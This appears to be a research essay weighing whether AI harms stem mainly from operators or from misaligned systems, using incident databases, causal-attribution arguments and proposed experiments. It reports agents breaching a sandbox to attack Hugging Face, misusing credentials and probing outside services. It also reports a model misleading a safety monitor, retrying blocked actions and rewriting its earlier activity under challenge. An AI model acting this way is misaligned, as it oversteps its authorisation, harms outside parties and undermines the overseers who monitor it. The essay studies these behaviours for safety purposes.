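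These numbers are only an illustration, because some work is much easier to check than to do. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a language a computer can verify, the person who runs the verifier doesn't have to follow the proof. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the same technique, formal verification, as a way to show that critical software meets its specification. An operator with an easy and reliable way to check the work can supervise a system far more capable than anyone on the staff.

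However, somebody has to write the specification, and it may leave out something people care about. The same problem causes trouble in training. If developers could easily measure everything they meant, they could reward exactly that, and models would have much less incentive to cheat. Training is therefore most likely to go wrong on the tasks that are hardest to supervise. For example, a verifier can confirm that a program sorts a list correctly, but it has no such test for whether an agent that spent a month reorganising a company did what the owners wanted.

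Another AI is the most promising supervisor for work like that. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that the defender has advantages, such as being able to inspect the system's internals. The record so far supports them to some extent, since routine monitoring could have caught every incident in METR's catalogue.

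But few of the agents in that catalogue hid their actions well. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do, so a supervisor can't assume that good behaviour under observation will continue. The supervising AI also needs supervision, as Wijk and colleagues found when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July attack.

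## Can counting incidents show which danger is larger?

Nobody can yet observe how well people will supervise systems much more capable than today's. Several organisations do publish figures on past incidents that seem to show whether people or AI systems caused more of them, but the figures depend heavily on what each organisation collects and how it assigns a cause.

### What the collections contain

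The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, or near harm, from AI systems in use. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Each event gets a number, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1,828.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, relies on software instead. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early December, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

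The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI did harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A warning is enough to count as a hazard. The hazards that the OECD's monitor lists for December 2 include Elon Musk's remarks that AI could cause human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes. The monitor has more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database without documenting ten times as much harm.

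The AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists possible risks rather than events. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) extracted these risks from documents that classify what could go wrong with AI. The March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers sorted most of them by cause, intent and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, when a system goes into use. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. The rest came from the interaction of the two or had no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and 62% arose after deployment, compared with 13% before.

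The 42% attributed to AI and the 38% attributed to people are shares of the risks that authors chose to describe, so they don't show that the systems themselves are the larger danger. If ten more researchers published lists of ways AI could take over the world, AI's share would rise even if nothing had happened. In the repository's first version, from 2024, AI accounted for 51% and people for 34%, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. The researchers have since more than doubled the number of risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't capture how likely or severe any of the risks are.

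### What does "caused by AI" mean?

The AI Incident Database publishes an automatic classification of 988 incidents, a little over half of its collection, using the repository's categories. The classifier attributed 699 incidents (71%) mainly to AI, 281 (28%) mainly to people and the other eight to something else.

This is weaker evidence against the view that blames operators than it first appears, because the classifier also marked 416 incidents as intentional. It attributed only 289 incidents to people or to "other", so it must have marked at least 127 as both intentional and caused by AI. This may be because the definitions count an AI system as the cause when it generates harmful content, so a fake video that a fraudster ordered can be classified under "AI".

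Few of the 699 seem to involve misalignment. The classifier put 261 incidents in the category for failures and limitations of AI systems, and 253 of those in a subcategory for systems that lack ability or reliability, such as a bad fraud detector. That leaves at most eight for the category's other subcategories, which include AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's. The 988 incidents may include few of the agent attacks of 2026, though, so the database probably contains more misalignment cases now.

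A second project, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, has used language models to classify 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It marks about half as intentional, compared with 42% in the other classification. Neither figure is obviously wrong, because the two projects classified different sets of incidents with different software.

### Who reports what?

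Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against using them to measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched earlier local press coverage for other incidents. A similar search in another small country might well find as many.

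The dates are uneven too. One of the 148 incidents is a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years keep changing as the database grows. Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but more harm, wider use of AI and more eagerness to report incidents could each have contributed.

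Some harms are much more likely than others to make the news. A lawyer who cites an invented case may end up in a public ruling, and a fraud victim may go to the police. An agent that cheats in a company's internal test has no outside victim, so outsiders usually learn of it only if the company publishes the case. Even attacks on outsiders can take months to be reported as AI incidents, as happened with the RubyGems attack and Anthropic's January incident.

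These gaps hide misalignment in particular, but misuse also goes unrecorded when fraud victims don't realise AI was involved or a secret police force conceals its methods. News coverage may also favour dramatic incidents, such as a break-out at a famous company, over routine ones, such as yet another fake investment advert. Because both kinds of incident can be missed, adding a percentage to one side won't correct the totals.

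### What does one incident count for?

Incidents of very different sizes each get one number. Incident 1492 is the missile strike on the school in Minab. Incident 1477 is an attempt to get a Florida couple to pay a fake vet's bill, using an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. A Taiwanese gang accused of defrauding more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software also has one number. Three separate events in October share a single number. In these, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

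Weighting each incident by its severity would help if people could agree on the weights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated ten kinds of harm for each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Incomplete reports probably contributed to the low agreement, since the reviewers could use only what the reports contained.

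The databases also don't record how often people used AI and nothing went wrong. Atherton put 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation and 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If people used image and voice generators a hundred times as much as agents, the second group would have about 40 times as many incidents per use as the first, but nobody knows the real ratio. The second group also mixes different kinds of danger. It includes both a criminal who used a language model to run ransomware and an agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop.

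An incident database records only the runs that went wrong, but organizations that run tests also know the total number of runs. They can calculate how often incidents happen, which can give a very different impression from a count alone. Agents acted against outsiders in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found about one incident in every 47,000 runs. Part of the difference is that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Irregular, which built Anthropic's exercises, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that when a fictional company's name matched a real domain, the models stayed inside the simulation in "the vast majority of runs".

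### One attack, coded two ways

The automatic classification uses definitions based on one main cause, but an event can have several causes, each necessary for it to happen. The label can then depend on the coder's judgment, as it does for the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* describes models that operated beyond the sandbox's intended boundaries after finding a flaw, which points to AI as the cause. The same record includes a New York Times article reporting that two OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier and been ignored. A coder who gave more weight to that article could choose "human".

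The other two questions are no easier:

| Question | One defensible answer | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was the main cause? | Human: OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had misused the network | AI: the agents found the flaws and carried out the attack |
| Was the harm intentional? | No: OpenAI wanted to measure its models and didn't want a break-in | Yes: the agents broke in to learn about the scorer |
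| When did it occur? | Before deployment: most of the agents ran on an unreleased model | After deployment: some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public |

Whether the attack counts as intentional depends on whose goal the coder considers, because the taxonomy defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definitions allow a coder to classify the attack either as a company's testing accident (human, unintentional, before deployment) or as the act of a rogue machine (AI, intentional, after deployment).

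In *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), the OECD's software attributes the attack to two causes, the system's "malfunction and unauthorized use". The first suggests that the machine went wrong and the second that somebody used it without permission, although nobody had ordered the attack.

More consistent coding wouldn't solve this. In the MIT test, every language model matched the reviewers' final answers on cause, intent and timing more often than the two reviewers had initially matched each other. But a model can consistently apply a rule that discards half of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a better method, which aviation investigators use to classify causes at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision and the wider organisation. The Hugging Face attack would have entries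 at all four. Investigators would learn more from this method, but it wouldn't produce separate totals for people and machines.

### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the four years since, no AI system has caused millions of deaths, either by itself or when used by a terrorist. This is very weak evidence about how likely such an event is.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through four is (1 − *p*)⁴.

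| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 53% | 5% |

By the usual 95% standard, statisticians reject a value of *p* if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. Four clean years therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 53%, because 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. Almost nobody believes the chance was that high, and there are other reasons to think it was far lower. But we can't tell from the clean record alone whether the yearly chance was 1% or 25%. Ruling out 10% would take 29 clean years, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

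The chance is also unlikely to stay the same while the systems change. Suppose it is 0.1% in the first year, then 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 30% in the following years. The world would have a 90% chance of getting through the first four years safely, and people would have learned almost nothing about the fifth. These numbers are invented, and better safeguards could make the chance fall instead. But a safe 2023 is poor evidence about the danger from agents that can find unknown flaws and work together for days, because the models of 2023 couldn't do that.

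The same arithmetic applies to catastrophic misuse, so the lack of catastrophes so far doesn't favour either side. The record can't help us estimate the risk of human extinction, because people can only consult it if extinction hasn't happened.

### What the counts do support

The counts are more useful for judging the harm that AI is doing now. Malicious use is the largest category of reported incidents in both automatic classifications. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, as malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 cases in that category.

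The newest entries look similar. Of the 148 incidents from May to July, Atherton grouped 64 under scams, political influence and sexual imagery. These include all 15 Kosovo entries, but without those the share is still 49 of 133, or 37%. Another 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, many of them citations that AI invented and nobody checked. Misuse and overreliance therefore appear to account for much of the reported harm. This supports the modest claim that most AI harm so far has come through people, but doesn't prove it, because these are counts of incidents and not of money or lives lost.

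The trend also points towards misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents in the tracker classified as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to people. The share attributed to systems that lacked ability or reliability fell. We would expect this pattern if AI were becoming more competent and criminals were using it, but growing press interest in deepfakes could also produce it.

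A falling share doesn't mean that fewer people suffer from bad systems. If 40 of 100 incidents involve such systems one year and 45 of 150 do the next, the share falls from 40% to 30% while the number rises. A bank can still reasonably conclude from the database that it will see more fakes next year. A company about to give a new agent access to the internet can conclude very little, because the database contains few similar cases and doesn't record how often such agents behaved well.

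## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Situations in which the two views predict different results would provide better evidence than incident counts. The question "What was the main cause of this incident?" often has no answer.

### Two causes that can't share the blame

Suppose an operator gives an agent a long task. The agent tends to attack outsiders when it gets stuck, and the operator's safeguards are weak. These invented figures show the chance of an incident in one run, and how it changes if someone fixes the safeguards, the agent's behaviour or both:

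| | Weak safeguards | Good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved system | 40% | 4% |
| Well-behaved system | 1% | 0.1% |

Fixing only the safeguards lowers the incident rate by 36 percentage points, which prevents 90% of the incidents, and fixing only the behaviour lowers it by 39 points, which prevents 97.5%. People who blame the operator for poor safeguards and people who blame the system for its behaviour can therefore each truthfully say that their fix would have prevented at least 90% of the incidents. The separate reductions add up to 75 points, but fixing both lowers the rate by only 39.9.

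The sum is too large because it includes most incidents twice. In 1,000 runs with a badly behaved system and weak safeguards, we would expect 400 incidents. If neither fix ever causes an incident, 351 of these need both faults, so either fix alone would prevent them. Another 39 come from bad behaviour that would get past good safeguards, 9 from weak safeguards that would fail even with a well-behaved system, and 1 would happen even with both fixes.

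Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe diseases as the result of combinations of component causes. Each component is necessary to its particular combination, but none is sufficient alone. Smoking doesn't give everyone cancer, because the disease also requires other components, such as genetic susceptibility. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give an example with 35 cases of disease among 1,000 imaginary people exposed to smoking, asbestos or both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because 21 cases need both exposures. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes a debate about whether such shares may add up to more than 100%. They can, as long as nobody treats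 them as separate parts of one total.

Averaging over the order of the fixes would still make the shares add up. Fixing the behaviour saves 39 points if it comes first but only 3.9 if it comes after the safeguards. The average is 21.45 points, which leaves 18.45 for the safeguards. But this is only a bookkeeping rule, and an operator who made just one of the fixes would not save the amount assigned to it.

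Fixing the behaviour cuts the risk fortyfold with either set of safeguards, and fixing the safeguards cuts it tenfold with either system. These figures show how much each fix helps, but they don't make the behaviour "the" cause, because even stronger safeguards might cut the risk a hundredfold without changing the incidents that had already happened.

### What but-for reasoning can show

An investigator can look for but-for causes by imagining the event without one condition at a time. The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if the agents had kept to their task, or if their computers had had no route to the internet. The agents' behavior and the internet access were therefore both but-for causes, and this method doesn't rank them.

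Asking whether an incident would have happened without a particular factor can be more reliable than asking for its main cause. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to look for 12 traits in news reports of incidents, such as an AI being imaginative where the work called for a practical one, and to judge whether each incident would have happened without the traits it found. Human raters who did this for 100 incidents agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model identified an unsuitable trait as a contributor to 179 of 214 incidents. Treating any unsuitable trait as misalignment is much broader than limiting the term to systems that pursue outcomes nobody intended, and a similar question about the operators might well have produced a similar number.

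But-for reasoning goes wrong when an event has more causes than it needed. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so the reasoning absurdly implies that neither did any damage. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have gone ahead if any one of the roughly 700 agents that took part had been missing. To test whether the agents caused it, an investigator has to imagine removing the whole group, or the tendency its members shared.

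Statistics from many cases may also mislead people about a single one. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) notes that a court may want to know how likely an exposure is to have caused one person's illness, and that people have answered with the share of cases attributed to the exposure. In the invented example, better safeguards would prevent 90% of incidents, but the records of one incident might show that the agent escaped through a flaw those safeguards wouldn't have closed.

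People can agree on every fact and still name different main causes, which explains much of the disagreement. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that we blame a fire on a dropped cigarette rather than on oxygen because oxygen is normally present. In a factory that has to keep oxygen out, we would blame the leak that let it in. Similarly, security practitioners expect software to misbehave, so they blame the missing air gap. Alignment researchers expect networks to have holes and staff to make mistakes, so they blame the system that took advantage of them.

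### Where the predictions differ

The two views predict different outcomes when conditions change. The operator view holds that competent, well-meaning operators would avoid nearly all the harm while keeping most of the benefit, whereas the systems view holds that capable systems would still do serious harm even when such people operate them. In the last column of the table, "clear" means the cases give a definite answer, "mixed" means they conflict or fit both views, and "missing" means nobody has collected the evidence.

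| What to check | Prediction of the operator view | Prediction of the systems view | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does harm change as systems become more capable? | Harm from bad answers falls, and misuse may rise | Harm that nobody asked for rises, even with the same safeguards | Mixed |
| Does it nearly vanish among competent, well-meaning operators? | Yes | No | Missing |
| Did anyone want the outcome? | Somebody did, or people trusted a bad answer | Nobody did, but the system kept working towards it | Clear |
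| Does it recur across independent operators? | Only where operators are careless | Yes, with the same systems | Mixed |
| Do better safeguards alone end it? | Yes, and the system stays useful | No, or only by making the system much less useful | Mixed |
| Does the system work against attempts to stop it? | Rarely, and without success | Yes, and more effectively as systems improve | Mixed |

**Capability.** Epic's second sepsis model makes fewer errors than its first, as the operator view predicts. Meanwhile, agents have become able to break into companies. OpenAI found that its agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack when they had harder tasks and reasoned for longer. But a more capable model isn't always worse behaved. Anthropic ran eight models through its simulation of the Mythos 5 hacking exercise. Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12%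 of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 21%. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, did so in 33%, far below Mythos 5's 82%. These rates don't measure how much damage each model could do when it misbehaved, which probably grows with capability.

**Careful operators.** Evidence on whether careful operators also have incidents would bear most directly on the dispute, but almost none exists. In every known attack by agents on outsiders where the operator has described its safeguards, the operator had left out a precaution. The operator view predicts this, but we would also see it if careful operators had incidents that nobody published, or if hardly any operators were careful. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses 18 incidents from between February and September 2026, and notes that its collection includes no cases in which nothing went wrong and that only AISI reported how many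 runs its incidents came from. Robodebt is an exception that allows a comparison, because the same department had checked discrepancies with employers for years without similar harm.

Human intentions clearly distinguish misuse from the other routes to harm. The attacker in Argentina wanted to break into a healthcare organisation, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, and nobody in the US military wanted a false report about a Chinese ship. The AI's persistence then distinguishes misalignment from overreliance. OpenAI's agents kept trying for days, while the chatbot in the ship case seems only to have given a wrong answer.

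**Recurrence.** Mythos 5 attacked outsiders while working for two operators, Anthropic and AISI. AISI ran seven models in the same evaluation, so its record is close to an experiment. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, while the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none of their 44 combined. If these six models were equally prone to overstepping and the runs were independent, the chance of all nine cases coming from Mythos 5 would be about 1 in 900. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind, but the choice of model still seems to have mattered a great deal.

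The operators weren't fully independent either. Both had switched off the filters against hacking, and neither watched the runs live, so shared bad practices could explain why both had incidents.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If all three had to coincide, milder versions of the behaviour should be rare elsewhere. But the same report describes agents in training using other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. One agent used an exposed credential to look for a missing file. Two weeks later, in unrelated work, agents found six more credentials and used them to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face.

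Lemieux and Abouzeid describe three more cases that the research organisation Transluce found in public records from May and June. Agents on ordinary research tasks probed public data services for security flaws after normal requests failed. One of the services belonged to an Australian government health agency, and the probing began within minutes of a blocked download. None of the attempts worked. Two of the cases appear to involve OpenAI's agents, so they add more evidence about one company's training than about independent operators.

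**Safeguards.** Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is the best evidence for the operator view. Cutting off access would not have limited these tests, which were meant to run offline, but there is much less evidence about agents that need to be online.

How well some safeguards work also depends on the behaviour of the system they are meant to restrain. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the invented example, good safeguards worked equally well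 with either system, but a badly behaved system can weaken a monitor like this one. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

**Resistance.** An agent in AISI's tests rewrote its earlier activity when someone challenged it, and agents on the German wiki saved copies of pages that a moderator was deleting. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a filter that checks each action before it runs. When the filter blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different one, which the filter also blocked.

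By contrast, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task before and during its incident, but a faulty setup kept it running. Some of OpenAI's agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. Outside the laboratory, agents have worked around obstacles to finish their tasks, but none is known to have done so to avoid being shut down permanently.

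### Experiments that vary one thing at a time

The most useful study would keep the tasks the same and vary the model and the safeguards separately. AI companies have already done parts of it.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. It tested eight models it had released or put into production, and none attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The task and the safeguards were the same, so the difference must come from the training. OpenAI instead kept the model the same and measured how far ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce attacks on its infrastructure.

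OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked. Anthropic made smaller changes when it replayed the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which the model accessed or attacked the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was real | 67% |
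| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The operator could have prevented the harm with a one-sentence instruction. Such an instruction belongs partly to both fixes, because the operator chooses it but it works by changing what the system tries to do. A good study would therefore vary instructions separately from physical barriers such as an air gap.

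The full experiment would include models from several developers and at least three levels of safeguards. Half the tasks would have a permitted solution and half would not because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, nobody can tell how much blocked tasks contribute without comparing them with feasible ones under identical safeguards. The researchers would also measure how much useful work each agent finished, since otherwise the strictest safeguards would always look best, even if they stopped the agent from doing anything.

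Such a study needs many runs. The five models with no incidents in AISI's tests had 44 runs between them, which is only enough to rule out incident rates above about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an incident for each combination of model, safeguards and task. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents for a single test could afford this, but most outside researchers couldn't.

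Realism is harder to achieve. The objection that the AI may only have been role-playing applies to every run with severe harm in Anthropic's simulated exercise. The AI that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the measured rates of such behaviour are probably too high. Future rates may be too low, because Anthropic has made these scenarios part of its standard tests and developers can train models to do well on familiar tests. Outside researchers could reduce both problems by building new decoy companies on a closed network and keeping the details secret.

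They would also need a wide range of situations. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. But in the later exercise, Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs, about half as often as Mythos 5.

Experiments can't show how real operators behave, so the missing evidence about careful operators has to come from observing them at work. Researchers would first write down which safeguards count as competent, then recruit companies that have them and record every run of their agents for a year, including the uneventful ones. If researchers set the standard afterward, they could treat any failure as proof that the operator was careless, which would make the operator view true by definition.

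The same approach could settle some arguments about overreliance. The Pentagon could give one group of planners the database as it stood before the strike on the school in Minab, and another group the same database with Maven's recommendations. If both groups chose the school equally often and reviewed it equally briefly, the strike would probably have happened without AI. The Pentagon could also give some planners in each group the analyst's 2019 note to test whether they would have acted on it.

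### Investigations with full access

Experiments show what tends to happen, but investigators still have to find out what happened in a particular case. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence that an agent acted separately from confidence about why it acted. For the attack on Hugging Face, they have high confidence that an agent acted and medium confidence about why. Anthropic's incidents show why the distinction is useful. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation from operational failure to misalignment, but never doubted that its models had carried out the attacks.

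Accident researchers look for weaknesses that happen to line up across several layers of defence. In the July attack, one such weakness was in Hugging Face's own defences. Lemieux and Abouzeid, citing the company's investigation, write that its security system detected the attack from the first signals but failed to rate the alert as critical and call in the staff on duty. A working alarm might have limited the damage, so this failure may be a but-for cause of some of the harm. As Lemieux and Abouzeid point out, that doesn't mean the victim had a duty to prevent someone else's attack.

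OpenAI holds the most important missing evidence about July. Wijk and colleagues could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI set the dates they were to examine. Their agreement didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the questions on which the views differ most. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of their report wanted companies to grant investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates air crashes and can compel companies to hand over records.

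METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is a step in that direction. According to Anthropic, it runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. But Anthropic agreed voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

To test both views on a case like July's, investigators would need training records that show when the behaviour first appeared and whether the company had rewarded it. They would also need internal messages that show who knew about the warnings and what they decided. These messages would have to go back a long way because, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, a single episode can't show whether an organisation had gradually got used to ignoring warnings. Finally, investigators would need a working copy of the model in a secure facility to replay the incident with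 one condition changed, which Wijk and colleagues couldn't do.

### What should change people's minds?

People can draw opposite lessons from the same report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic", while many security practitioners think it was prosaic and OpenAI made it sound exotic. More transcripts of agents behaving strangely won't resolve this disagreement, and neither will another incident at a company that skipped basic precautions, because both sides already expect to see them.

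Supporters of the operator view should change their minds if operators who met a standard set in advance kept having serious incidents while their agents did ordinary work, or if the same safeguards became less effective with each new generation of models. Suppose that good safeguards cut the chance of an incident from 40% to 4% with this year's model, but only from 40% to 20% with next year's. The risk without good safeguards would be the same for both models, but a careful operator would be five times as likely to have an incident with the new one.

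People who fear the systems more than their operators should change their minds if several generations of more capable agents worked online, with real credentials and safeguards that ordinary companies could afford, and serious incidents stayed rare. This evidence would be more convincing if researchers had looked for hidden misbehaviour, since a low count could also mean that the agents had become better at concealing it. One year with few incidents would not be enough, because the systems view is mainly about systems that don't exist yet.

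A third possible result is that harm depends mostly on how a developer trained the model, and much less on how capable it is or who runs it. This would count against both views. Anthropic's simulation of the attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for it, since the ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked and the version trained to cheat often did. If the same held for real work, a careful operator could still suffer serious harm from a badly trained model, contrary to the operator view. But capable systems would not be inherently dangerous, because developers could prevent most of the harm by training them differently.

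## Does the answer change what should be done?

Governments and companies have to choose precautions before anyone has run the experiments that could settle the dispute. Their choice depends partly on which harm they expect, because the remedies for overreliance, misuse and misalignment have little in common, and some remedies for one can make another worse.

### Which remedies fit which harms?

An institution that might trust a bad system should test it on its own cases before buying it. Michigan's researchers ran such a test on Epic's sepsis model, but only after hospitals had adopted it. The institution should also give people a clear way to challenge a decision, because even when a detector is accurate, most of the people it flags can be innocent. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggested that training staff helps less than one might hope.

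None of this stops criminals from misusing AI. Developers can make misuse harder by blocking dangerous requests, checking who their customers are and restricting who may download a model. Potential victims can repair their systems and connect fewer of them to the internet. Blocking requests can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, so defenders may need access that the public doesn't get.

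Fixing misalignment requires changing the model's training, which only the developer can do. The operator can contain the model by limiting its credentials, cutting it off from the internet and monitoring what it does. Slower development would give researchers more time to find faults before the next model arrives. It would also delay useful systems, and a company that slowed down alone might lose customers to one that didn't. Slower development would not have helped the victims of Robodebt, which used no AI.

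| Remedy | Overreliance | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a system on the operator's own cases | Helps a lot | Little effect | Helps, unless the system behaves better in tests |
| A right of appeal | Helps a lot | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limits on who can use a model | Little effect | Helps, unless anyone can download it | Little effect |
| Cutting an agent off from the internet | Little effect | Little effect | Helps a lot, but rules out much useful work |
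| Training a model to do what its operator wants | Helps somewhat | Can make it worse | Helps |

### Can a more obedient system be more dangerous?

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, covers the last row of the table and argues that work on alignment can make catastrophic misuse easier. A would-be dictator with a plan of many steps needs a system that carries out each step reliably. A badly aligned system is dangerous in its own way, but it might stray from the plan or pursue something else, and better alignment removes that obstacle.

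The methods developers use are also general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The procedure works equally well whether they prefer kind answers or cruel ones. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that a related method, in which an AI does the comparing, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can retrain a model can remove that training cheaply.

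Some safety research aims to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or change their goals. A corrigible system is safer if its developer made a mistake, but it is also easier for a thief or a dictator to repurpose.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inevitable. A system aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would refuse to help one group crush another. It also matters whether a system's goals change when its owners' goals do. Suppose a government trains a system to uphold the constitution. If the system keeps that goal whatever later presidents want, it is of little use to one who plans a coup, but a slight error in its training would be hard to fix. A system that adopts each new president's goals would be easier to correct but more useful for a coup.

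They see three ways to reduce the trade-off:

- **Robustness** research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This makes it harder to trick a model into helping with a crime, without making the model better at following every wish. A perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect, however.
- **AI control** doesn't try to shape what a system wants, and its monitoring can also use information about who is using the system and for what.
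- **Governance** can restrain the people as well as the system, for example by requiring outside checks on a developer.

They also propose a research programme on ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone finer control over AI. They want researchers who publish an alignment method to assess whether it could help people with bad intentions. They want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by anyone who steals a model, since tests limited to ordinary users leave out the people with the most control.

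The argument concerns future systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that it is speculative. It probably matters less for today's common crimes. Models have written phishing emails on request for years, so making them more obedient adds little to what a fraudster can do. Greater obedience should matter more for plans that need weeks of reliable work. OpenAI's agents showed in July that partial alignment can combine both dangers. They obeyed the instruction to hack and managed to break into a company, but they disobeyed the instruction to use only the permitted method.

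### What helps under either view?

Many social measures avoid the trade-off because they don't make a model more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list several that plausibly reduce both takeover and catastrophic misuse: independent risk assessments before a system goes into use, clear liability, identity checks on customers who rent a lot of computing power, and less racing between companies or countries. They would also require developers to present a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. None of these is certain to work, but if one of them reduces misuse, that is no reason to think it increases misalignment.

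Publishing a model for anyone to download is an exception to this pattern. It lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also lets more people remove the model's safeguards.

A government that is unsure which view is right has a good reason to favour measures that help in both cases. Suppose it can afford only one of three measures, and that the total harm would be the same under either view. These invented figures show the share of harm each measure would prevent:

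| Measure | If operators are the main danger | If the systems are the main danger | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training and rules for operators | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Better-behaved systems | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Investigations and liability | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A government that thinks both views equally likely should choose investigations and liability. If it is more than 60% sure of one view, it should choose the measure designed for that view. The dispute therefore matters most to people who are fairly confident and have little money. A government that can pay for several measures should usually combine them, since weak safeguards and bad behaviour make each other worse.

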